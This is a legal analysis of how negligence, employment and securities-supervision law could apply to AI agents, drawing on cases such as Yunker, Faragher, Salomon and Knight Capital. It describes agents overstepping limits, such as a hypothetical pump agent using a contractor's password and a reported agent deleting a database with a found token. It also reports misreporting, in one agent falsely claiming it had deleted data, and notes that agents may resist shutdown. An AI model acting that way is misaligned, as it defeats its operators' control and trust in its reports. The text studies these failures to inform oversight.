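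### Breaking a statute and complying with one

Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can prove breach without any debate about reasonableness. The doctrine usually applies only if the legislature meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim, and if the defendant has no good excuse. Some states treat the violation as conclusive, and others treat it as evidence for the jury.

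Trimarco shows how strictly a court may apply the second condition. New York's safety-glass law covered only enclosures installed after 1 July 1973, and Trimarco's door was older. The trial judge let jurors consider the law alongside other evidence but warned them that it did not apply. The jury put Trimarco's damages at $400,000, less 40 per cent for his own carelessness. The appeal court agreed that the evidence of custom was strong enough to support a verdict, but ordered a new trial on liability because the jury should not have seen the law. AI laws with thresholds and start dates will produce the same disputes. Reporting duties also raise a problem of causation. A developer that reports an incident a month late has broken the law, but the delay did not cause that incident. It might have caused the next one, if an earlier warning would have led somebody to fix the fault.

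Complying with an official standard is weaker evidence of care than violating one is of negligence. Choi says that compliance can be persuasive but is not automatic proof of care. A statute normally sets a minimum, and its drafters may not have considered the danger in question. The federal radio law in force in 1928 dealt with ships carrying at least 50 people, and Hand did not treat the omission of tugs as permission for them to go without radios.

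Some legislatures offer more certainty through a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The best-known one that mentions NIST is in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper (2025) describes substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI as one of the act's safe harbours. The enacted wording is narrower and rather poorly drafted. It protects a defendant that discovers its own violation by means such as feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. Compliance with NIST's profile, or another recognised framework, is a condition attached to the internal review. On that reading, the clause does not protect a company that complies fully with NIST's profile but never discovers its violation.

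The act also presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but none of the chapter's main prohibitions sets a general duty of reasonable care. They concern things like intentionally encouraging self-harm or intending to discriminate. Only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, apart from some follow-up sanctions by licensing agencies, and private people cannot sue under it. Neither the presumption nor the safe harbour appears to apply to an ordinary negligence claim. A Texan bookseller could still bring one, and the property company could offer its NIST paperwork as evidence that it had been careful.

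Colorado came closer to writing negligence into an AI statute. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The impact assessments it called for would also have counted towards a safe harbour against the attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty of reasonable care (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

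The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* is mostly about disclosure. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, so it doesn't cover an agent that runs pumps. Developers must tell deployers about the tool's known limitations and how to monitor it, and both must keep records for at least three years. The act creates no new right to sue, and it states twice that complying with it is no defence under any other law, so a company can't defend a negligence case by showing that it complied.

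A claimant might still find the act useful. It lets someone who suffers an adverse decision ask for "meaningful human review", and it defines the phrase. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, look at the primary evidence, understand the tool's main limitations, and not simply default to its output. Few American statutes describe a competent human reviewer in so much detail. An expert in a case about an agent's approval queue could borrow the description. The defendant would answer that the legislature wrote it for reviews conducted after a decision, and required those reviews only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

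## What does employment law ask of those who supervise workers?

Courts were deciding whether employers had properly supervised their workers long before Colorado's legislature described a competent reviewer. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm its workers do on the job, even if it was careful. Other claims concern the employer's own carelessness. Negligent hiring means taking on someone whom a reasonable check would have shown to be dangerous in that job. Negligent training means sending people to work unprepared. Negligent supervision means failing to control workers on the job, and negligent retention means keeping them on after signs of danger.

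States draw the lines between these claims differently, but the central question is much the same: what the employer knew or should have known about the worker, and what it then did. As elsewhere in negligence, the harm must also match the risk the employer knew about.

Yunker v. Honeywell (Minnesota Court of Appeals, 1993) shows how the claims differ. Randy Landin worked for Honeywell until 1979, when he went to prison for strangling a colleague. Honeywell rehired him as a custodian in 1984. Over the next few years he harassed women at work, challenged a man to a fight and threatened to kill another colleague. Honeywell transferred him twice during that time. In 1988 he began threatening Kathleen Nesser, who had turned him down. She asked her supervisor for help and requested a transfer. On 1 July she found a death threat scratched on her locker. Landin stopped coming to work and resigned,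 and on 19 July he shot her dead outside her home.

The negligent hiring claim failed because a custodian had limited contact with other people, and the court did not want to make former prisoners unemployable. The negligent supervision claim failed too, because the killing involved neither Honeywell's premises nor its property. But the court let the negligent retention claim go to trial. Even if Honeywell's judgment of the custodian in 1984 was fair, the company had four more years of evidence about him by the summer of 1988.

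How much checking an employer must do before hiring depends on what the job gives the worker access to. Ten years earlier, Minnesota's highest court had upheld a verdict against a landlord that gave an apartment manager a passkey without properly looking into his criminal record. He used the key to enter a tenant's apartment and rape her. An AI agent with a building's passwords has access more like the manager's than the custodian's. The court's sympathy for former prisoners doesn't apply to an AI agent, because nobody owes it a second chance. A company can also test the agent over a thousand trial nights without invading anyone's privacy, which makes a failure to test harder to excuse than a failure to check references.

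### Two defences that describe good supervision

Beth Ann Faragher worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990, while two of her supervisors subjected female lifeguards to unwanted touching and lewd remarks. The city had a policy against sexual harassment but had never circulated it to the beach staff. Its officials did not try to keep track of the supervisors' conduct, and the policy did not assure employees they could complain to someone other than the harasser. In 1998 the Supreme Court held the city liable.

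In that case and Burlington Industries v. Ellerth, decided the same day, the Court also created a defence for employers whose supervisors harass staff. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly, and that the victim unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure or otherwise avoid harm. Employers cannot use the defence if the harassment led to an action such as dismissal or demotion.

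The half about the victim's conduct doesn't fit AI agents well, because the bookseller could hardly have complained about an agent she had never heard of. The half about the employer does apply, including the detail about complaints. Some companies let an AI agent answer their customer service inbox. Such a company repeats Boca Raton's mistake if complaints about the agent arrive in the same inbox and no person reads them.

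The other defence comes from workplace safety law. If a roofing company requires harnesses and a federal inspector sees a roofer working without one, the company can contest the citation by arguing that this was unpreventable employee misconduct. The defence requires that the company had a work rule designed to prevent the violation, communicated it to workers, took steps to discover violations, and enforced the rule when it found them. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the employer has to prove all this or the government has to disprove it. Many companies have a manual, but records of surprise site visits and of people sent home for breaking the rules are harder to produce. The defence is harder still if the person without a harness was the foreman, because a foreman who ignores a rule suggests that the company doesn't take it seriously.

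Neither defence would apply directly to the bookseller's claim, since one is for harassment suits and the other is for actions brought by a regulator. But few other parts of American law set out the steps of adequate supervision as clearly, and both sides in her case could use those steps as a checklist.

| What the employer does | With a worker | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | Checks history and references | Tests the agent before deployment, on tasks like the real ones |
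| Sets rules | Writes them down | Limits permissions, so that software blocks forbidden actions where it can |
| Communicates them | Trains staff | Gives clear instructions and tests whether the agent follows them |
| Discovers violations | Makes unannounced inspections | Monitors actions through logs the agent cannot alter |
| Enforces the rules | Warns, suspends or dismisses | Restricts the agent or withdraws it, and retests before restoring it |

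### The safety defence applied to the pump

In the stranger version of the flood example, the property company told its agent to leave the pump alone, but the agent found a contractor's password in an old mailbox. The company would want to argue that it had a rule and the agent broke it.

The company's rule, "Leave the pump alone", was too narrow because it protected only one machine, when the danger was an agent using logins that nobody had given it. The company also relied on the instruction alone. Cancelling old passwords and closing the mailbox would have worked whether or not the agent followed its instructions.

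Communication looks easier because the company can show the court the exact instruction, but an AI agent may not follow an instruction it receives. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites research in which AI models followed instructions less reliably as the constraints multiplied and the exchange grew longer. A careful company would have tested the agent on trial nights when it could meet its electricity target only by touching the pump.

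Now suppose that the building's control system kept a list of logins, and the list showed that the agent had used a tenant's password to dim the lobby lights on three nights in the previous month. Nobody read the list, though checking it would have taken only five minutes a week, so the company failed to take reasonable care to discover the misuse.

Suppose instead that a manager did read it and added a line telling the agent not to borrow passwords, but changed nothing else. This would be like giving a human worker a verbal warning, which might do some good, but for an agent it is an untested software change. To enforce the rule, the manager would have to cut off the agent's access to the mailbox, cancel the passwords, and rerun those three nights before letting the agent resume work.

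The company could still win if it had done all of this and checked the logs every week, and the agent had got in through a flaw in the pump's controller that even the manufacturer didn't know about. A jury could then reasonably find that the company had been careful. More often, as at PocketOS, a company will have written rules for the agent but left an access token where the agent could find it.

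### Is an AI agent enough like a worker?

Courts may well refuse to treat software as an employee. Negligent supervision usually requires a worker who has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one. A claimant can avoid this problem by pleading ordinary negligence and citing the employment cases only for what they show about careful supervision. This would also keep the company from blaming the AI as if it were a rogue employee.

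In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues that the law and economics of delegation rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement designed for people, which are hard to apply to AI agents. An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose. A developer could try to give it some self-interest, but that would create the conflicts of interest that the law is trying to remove. Kolt also thinks the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, which rewards and penalties don't address.

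That distinction doesn't fit every failure. The pump agent was competent, but it met its target by a method the company had forbidden. Employment law also covers incompetence, through the claim for negligent training. And deterrence is only part of the reason to dismiss a dangerous worker. Firing Landin in June 1988 might not have changed his character, but it would have kept him away from Nesser at work. Switching off an agent likewise keeps it from doing further harm, whether or not the threat deters it. Kolt points out that switching an agent off may be disruptive where a lot depends on it, and that some agents may be able to resist. A careful company would therefore keep a way to run the building by hand.

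Monitoring is the more serious worry, partly because agents work quickly and at scale, and partly because some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt quotes three law professors who find it odd to ask humans to check systems built to outperform them. Using other AI agents as monitors is promising, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they check, and a person or another program must still act on their alerts.

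Kolt also gives reasons why agents may be easier to supervise than people. Employers often have to guess what a worker was doing, but developers can make agents record everything they do. A company that has to guess what its agent did therefore probably chose not to keep the records. Developers can also read the reasoning an agent writes down, though it may not accurately reflect how the agent reached its decision. They can even build deliberately deceptive agents to test their safeguards, which no employer could do with its staff.

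### Duties an AI agent cannot fulfil

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and owes the principal certain duties. Cheong and colleagues consider the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience and conclude that AI agents can fulfil none of them. An AI agent cannot fulfil the duty of loyalty because its developer has shaped it before the user gives it any instructions, and because outsiders can insert instructions into the material it reads. Nor can it fulfil the duty of disclosure, since it cannot give a reliable account of what it knows or has done.

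Much of their evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues (2026). One agent handed over 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. A third told a researcher that it had deleted names from its memory when they were still in the text it was working from.

These duties protect the principal, so most of them would not help a stranger like the bookseller. The failures still matter to her, because a company that has read about them knows that an agent's own report is poor evidence. A sensible safety inspector would not check that a roofer is wearing his harness by phoning him to ask. Likewise, asking an agent whether it stayed within its permissions should not count as a step to discover violations.

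Cheong and colleagues say AI agents have no professional baseline like the one that licensing exams and malpractice cases have built up for doctors and brokers. That would be a serious gap if a court had to decide whether the agent behaved as a reasonable agent would. It matters less in a negligence case, because the court is judging the company and can compare one landlord or developer with others, even if nobody can say what a careful AI agent looks like.

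### Can design discipline software better than law disciplines people?

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2026) reply to Kolt and others that an AI agent is software, so there is no point in trying to manage it through rewards and punishments. They treat the law about human agents as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for engineering methods that satisfy it. They warn that treating software as a person could let companies use its legal personality to shield themselves from liability.

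Much of the engineering Desai and Riedl have in mind consists of APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 each can't buy any unless the shop's system accepts the order. That system can require the agent to identify itself and show that it has authority to pay. A human agent told to disclose the same facts can easily disobey, and the law can do little except punish him later. Desai and Riedl therefore call such software controls "arguably stronger" than legal discipline.

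They are right about what design can do, but design works only if somebody has set the permissions properly. The cloud provider's API accepted the PocketOS agent's request to delete the database because the token was valid. The pump's controller would likewise have accepted the contractor's password. An interface that checks only credentials cannot detect when the wrong person or agent is using valid ones.

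The safety defence exists because a roofing company cannot guarantee that its workers will keep their harnesses on, but a company can often make a violation by an AI agent impossible, for example by removing the agent's access to the pump. As the engineering improves, a company can call fewer violations unpreventable, and it deserves less credit for a rule that it only wrote into the agent's instructions.

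### One worker, thousands of copies

If one custodian threatens a colleague, his employer learns nothing about the other custodians. AI agents are different because, as a paper quoted by Kolt points out, a company can copy a single trained system as often as it likes. A failure by one copy may therefore be a warning about all of them.

Suppose the pump agent runs 3,000 buildings, and each copy has a one in 3,000 chance of borrowing a password on any given night. A landlord with one building would expect to see this about once in eight years, and could truthfully say it had never happened there. The developer would expect about one case a night across all the buildings. If it collected reports from its customers, it would have far more reason than the landlord to know about the danger, and a court could hold it responsible for failing to collect them. Once it knows, leaving the other 2,999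 copies running unchanged is very close to negligent retention. Replacing the copy that failed with an identical one would leave the same risk in place.

An incident involving one copy of a model is limited evidence about other copies. Copies behave differently if their instructions or permissions differ, so an incident in an office block may reveal little about how the same model will behave when answering emails for a dentist. The developer has to ask whether the conditions that led to the failure exist elsewhere. An update can also change every copy overnight. For this purpose, the new version is like a new hire, because a landlord's two years of clean logs from the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one.

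### Mobley v. Workday

The main employment case about an AI vendor is a discrimination case, not a negligence case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

The federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He tried again, arguing that Workday was the employers' agent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him. It argued that a vendor becomes an agent when an employer gives it significant authority to act on the employer's behalf, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*.

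Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed in July 2024. She relied on older cases holding that an agent can itself be liable if an employer has delegated traditional employer functions to it, and rejecting applicants is plainly one of those. In her view, as quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the software Mobley described was not applying employers' criteria "in a rote way" but "participating in the decision-making process". She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose (Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024)).

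The agent in this ruling is Workday, the company. Lin did not treat the software as an employee or as anyone's agent, so the case does not support suing a deployer for negligent supervision of an AI system. A disparate impact claim also does not require proof of carelessness. The ruling is more useful against developers because it suggests that a company selling software to do an employer's job may take on some of the employer's obligations, and that the argument for this is stronger when the software exercises more judgment.

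In June 2026 Lin also let most of the newer claims go ahead, including some under California law on behalf of applicants who live elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one concerns "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in an applicant's work history. Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. If the allegation is right, this reply does not answer it, because a work history is a qualification that can also reveal an illness. A company checking such a tool would have to examine whom it rejects as well as what information it uses.

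No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and deny class status for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on a disputed feature as from 112 that had.

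Workday's other main argument is that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. How much this argument helps Workday will depend on what the recruiters did, because a recruiter who never opens the applications at the bottom of the list has left those rejections to the software. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

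## What does securities law ask of supervisors, and how does it treat automated trading?

A manager at an American brokerage who fails to supervise a broker can lose the right to work in the industry, whereas a recruiter who lets software reject applicants unread will probably never face personal consequences. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, has had the power to punish such managers since 1964, and in its orders it explains in some detail what they should have done. A 2013 order concerns trading software that ran too fast for anyone to monitor.

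### Failing reasonably to supervise

Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, lets the SEC act against a brokerage that "has failed reasonably to supervise" another person who breaks the securities laws, if that person was subject to its supervision. The SEC can censure the firm, restrict its business, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration. A companion provision extends the liability to individuals who work at the firm. Fanto (2021) points out that the common law of agency had no such direct liability for supervisors. Unlike vicarious liability, these provisions hold managers liable for their own failures.

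The section also gives supervisors a defence if two conditions are both met. The firm must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation "insofar as practicable". The supervisor must have carried out their duties under those procedures and had no reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring the procedures.

Suppose a brokerage requires brokers to phone a customer before sending more than $10,000 out of the customer's account, and a branch manager checks the call log every week. If a broker steals money and forges convincing log entries, the manager has a good defence. But if the log shows twelve calls in the same minute on a Friday evening, the manager had reason to think the broker wasn't making them. The law doesn't assume that a violation proves bad supervision. In a case that began in 2014, an SEC administrative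 judge cleared Charles Yancey of failing reasonably to supervise two employees accused of helping their firm break the rules on short selling.

Only the SEC can enforce this section. Customers who lose money generally cannot sue under it, but they can sue for negligent supervision and cite the securities rules as evidence of what a careful brokerage does.

### Is an AI agent "another person"?

The act defines a person as a human being, a company or a government body, so an AI agent isn't one. Suppose a brokerage's agent puts a retired teacher's savings into a risky fund although she asked for something safe. The brokerage owes her the same duties as if a broker had picked the fund. But anyone who wanted to punish the branch manager under section 15(b)(4)(E) would have to name the person the manager failed to supervise. That person is the broker if one approved the purchase, but if nobody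 did, there may be no such person. Read literally, the section would let a firm reduce its managers' risk of punishment by replacing brokers with agents, which can't be what Congress wanted.

One solution is to supervise the people behind the software. In a notice published by the SEC (2016), FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerages under SEC oversight, proposed registering the staff mainly responsible for designing or significantly modifying trading algorithms, along with those who supervise that work day to day. The SEC approved the rule later that year, according to FINRA. The brokerage must supervise these people like any other registered staff. The rule doesn't cover engineers at an outside AI developer, because they don't work for the brokerage.

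The other way is to regulate the business itself. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every member firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Part of the rule concerns people, but it also requires each firm to have written procedures for supervising "the types of business in which it engages". An AI agent's trades are therefore covered even if no broker was involved. Final responsibility stays with the firm, so it cannot pass the duty to a software vendor.

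Rule 3110 also requires a qualified supervisor to review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. FINRA's supplementary guidance allows a firm to concentrate on the riskiest transactions, as the cold-store company should. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities or report to the people they supervise. The firm must also guard against supervisors going easy on someone who brings in a lot of revenue. A profitable AI agent creates the same temptation, because whoever pauses it has to explain the lost income. A company that uses a second copy of a model to monitor the first comes close to letting the agent supervise itself, though giving the second copy different instructions may help it catch some of the first one's mistakes.

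Like negligence law, the rule requires reasonable precautions but doesn't require that they work. It doesn't share negligence law's requirement of an injury, so FINRA can discipline a firm for a badly designed system before anyone has lost money.

### What a supervisor must do about a red flag

On 21 February 1991 the US Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes, with each bid capped at 35 per cent of the total. Paul Mozer, who ran the government bond desk at Salomon Brothers, bid the maximum for the firm, then entered two more bids of the same size in customers' names without their knowledge. Salomon got 56.7 per cent of the notes.

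According to the SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund, Thomas W. Strauss* (1992), Mozer admitted one of the false bids to his immediate boss, John Meriwether, on 24 April, after the Treasury had written to the customer about it. Meriwether called his behaviour career-threatening and asked whether he had done it before or since. Mozer falsely said no. Within a week the firm's president, Thomas Strauss, its chairman, John Gutfreund, and its chief lawyer, Donald Feuerstein, also knew. Feuerstein told the others that the bid was a criminal act and that they should report it. They agreed, but nobody told the government until August.

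Nobody investigated for almost three months. No one looked at the auction paperwork, which would have revealed the second false bid, or questioned Mozer's clerk, who had written the fictitious trade tickets on his orders. Mozer kept his full powers. On 25 April, the day after his confession, he inflated another customer's bid by $1 billion, and in May he did it again by $500 million. Each executive said afterwards that he had expected someone else to deal with the matter.

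The SEC held that the three supervisors should have found out what had happened and whether it had happened more than once. Until they knew, they should have watched Mozer more closely and limited what he could do, for example by keeping him away from customer bids or having someone verify them. They also should have settled which of them was responsible for each step. It was not enough to reprimand Mozer or to take his word that it had happened only once.

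Mozer's confession was more than a red flag, or sign of trouble. But the SEC said that supervisors must follow up even suggestions of irregularity and may not rely on an employee's unverified word. Without admitting or denying the findings, Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a securities firm. Strauss and Meriwether paid less and accepted suspensions of six and three months, respectively. Salomon paid $290 million over the wider scandal.

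Suppose a monitor catches a brokerage's AI agent sending one customer's cash to the wrong account. The staff tell the agent not to do it again and ask whether it has made similar transfers, and it says no. Meriwether handled Mozer in roughly this way. A careful firm would assign a named person to search the transfer logs for other cases, and would suspend the agent's power to move cash until the search was finished. These steps are easier to take with software than with the head of a bond desk, because the agent has no career to damage and no allies on the trading floor.

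Meriwether had one confession to consider, but a monitor may raise thousands of alerts a month, most of them false, and no firm can treat every alert like a confession. A firm can rank alerts by how much harm the suspected action would do and make sure that a person investigates the worst ones. It would be hard to defend ignoring an alert about misdirected cash because the monitor also flags email formatting.

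### Who counts as a supervisor?

The SEC did not charge Feuerstein, who did not manage Mozer, but it used his case to explain when a lawyer or compliance officer counts as a supervisor. The person must have enough "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the employee in question, and the job alone does not establish that. Once Feuerstein had joined in management's response, he shared the duty to see that someone acted. If the others kept ignoring him, he should have considered going to the board, resigning or telling the regulators.

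This alarmed compliance staff, who worried that giving advice would make them liable. A later case against a brokerage's general counsel, Theodore Urban, did little to settle who counts as a supervisor. An administrative judge had read the term broadly, but an evenly divided SEC dismissed the case, leaving the judge's decision without effect, according to Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer*. By analogy, at an AI developer, a head of safety who can pause an agent and who attends the meeting about what to do with it looks a lot like Feuerstein, while a safety researcher who can only write memos does not look like a supervisor.

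### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey brokerage, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its router program, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to a different part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which from then on would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

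In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

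The exchange's programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old code and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

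Over the next 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff could see an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show limits or raise alarms, and its figures were inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

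By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### The rule Knight broke

The SEC (2013) said the case was its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The rule, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokerages that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that are plainly erroneous or duplicated. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

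The SEC didn't charge anyone at Knight with failing to supervise. The technician who missed a server probably hadn't broken any securities law, so there was no obvious violation for a supervisor to have failed to prevent. The Market Access Rule didn't require one, because the rule applies directly to a firm's controls.

The SEC also found that Knight had "willfully" broken the rules on short selling, since many of the runaway orders sold shares that Knight had made no arrangement to borrow. In securities law, a person acts willfully if he knows what he is doing, even if he doesn't know he is breaking a rule. Nobody at Knight had chosen to make those sales, but the SEC treated the router's orders as the firm's own. The case settled, so no court tested that reasoning, but under it a brokerage would find it hard to blame its software.

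### Overseeing software that is too fast to watch

Most of the controls Knight lacked have fairly close equivalents for an AI agent, such as one that pays a company's invoices:

| What Knight lacked | What it could have done | Equivalent for an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| A second technician to check the installation | Found the missed server | A second person checks changes to the agent's model, instructions or permissions |
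| A retest after the 2005 change | Shown that Power Peg no longer stopped | Tests after every update |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Revealed orders that no customer had placed | Software that matches every payment to an unpaid invoice |
| A firm-wide limit that blocked further orders | Halted the trading automatically | A daily spending cap that the agent cannot raise |
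| Warnings that reached someone responsible | Given almost an hour and a half's notice | Alarms that go to a named person with the power to act |
| Guidance on when to disconnect | Let staff stop the router first and find the fault later | Authority to switch the agent off without asking a superior |

Under these controls, people set the limits and check the installation beforehand, software enforces the limits during trading, and a person with clear authority takes over when an alarm goes off, so nobody has to read 1,500 trades a second. For stock trading, the SEC has its own answer to the question that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce left open about systems too fast to review. It allows firms to trade at any speed, provided their software can stop the trading just as quickly.

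The cheapest control Knight lacked was a check by a second technician. If an hour of checking cost $100, it was worth doing as long as it cut the chance of a $460 million loss by more than one in 4.6 million. Knight itself bore most of that loss, so the case counts against the idea that companies will buy enough oversight out of self-interest. Some other traders got worse prices because of Knight's orders, but they lost only money, and the usual bar on claims for pure economic loss would have been an obstacle to a negligence suit. The Market Access Rule covers this kind of harm, which negligence law mostly does not.

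Any investigation that starts from a disaster will find a missing precaution. Knight did have controls at earlier stages of its system, and the SEC doesn't say how many other automated emails Knight's staff received that morning. But Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for making only the changes that would "prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". The manager who only added a line to the pump agent's instructions made the same mistake.

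The comparison with AI agents is weaker for work whose correct output is hard to define. A router's correct output is easy to define because the child orders should never add up to more than the parent order, and payments and invoices are similarly simple. But arithmetic can't show whether an agent gave a customer good advice or negotiated a sensible contract. A company needs a monitor that can judge such work, and the monitor will miss some bad advice and flag some good advice.

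### FINRA's advice on trading algorithms

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) drew on several years of investigations into firms whose trading systems had gone wrong. It contains one plain obligation, that firms "must have appropriate policies and procedures in place to review and test" their trading algorithms, including after launch. Almost everything else in it is a list of practices firms should consider.

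Several of FINRA's suggestions would suit AI agents almost unchanged. FINRA recommends starting a new algorithm on a small scale and expanding its use only as results come in. People other than its developers should test it outside the live system, and the firm should be able to disable it in very few steps. The firm should also have a plain summary of the algorithm's purpose, so that supervisors can understand it without reading the code. FINRA also recommends monitoring how a firm's algorithms behave together, because two of them may trade with each other and make the market look busier than it is. A company with one AI agent that orders inventory and another that sets prices would have a similar reason to monitor them together.

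FINRA concedes that a reasonable programme won't foresee every failure, so a firm can suffer a serious failure without having broken the rules. It also warns that following the whole list would not necessarily satisfy a firm's obligations.

### What FINRA says about AI agents

FINRA's 2026 annual oversight report, released in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the relevant chapter, *GenAI*, FINRA says its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110 therefore binds a firm that uses agents, as does the Market Access Rule if the agents' orders go directly to an exchange.

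The passage about agents lists risks but adds no new duties. The risks include agents that exceed their authority, reasoning too complicated to trace, and badly designed rewards that lead an agent to act against investors' interests. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions, but it doesn't say that a person must approve anything.

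Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's supervisory obligations change materially once an AI system can take action. That overstates what FINRA wrote, although the facts a firm must deal with certainly change. DLA Piper more cautiously infers that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, or adapted quality testing, before it will accept a firm's generative AI procedures as reasonably designed. This seems right, because a brokerage with neither would struggle to explain what its supervisory system consisted of.

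In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described AI agents that generate and execute trading strategies with varying human oversight. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that clear limits on authority and good logs were becoming baseline expectations, though FINRA had not formally changed its rules.

The next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, went further. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggested that firms give agents narrow access to systems, keep detailed logs and make clear who has the authority to shut an agent down. It also suggested keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A firm that followed this advice could not run the trade-executing agents that FINRA had described in January. A quarter of member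 firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

A firm can lawfully decline these FINRA suggestions. But if a brokerage gives an AI agent access to its payment system and the agent empties a customer's account, the customer's lawyer will ask why the firm didn't follow them. The firm would have a respectable answer if it had capped the agent's spending and tested the cap every month.

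### Directors have a much lighter duty

The Market Access Rule requires a chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC treated this as a violation, even though it was a drafting mistake that he hadn't noticed. Directors of an ordinary American company can be much more careless than that without becoming liable for poor oversight.

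For most large American companies, the directors' duty of oversight comes from the law of Delaware, where the companies are incorporated. In the Caremark case of 1996, shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them. He also called failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

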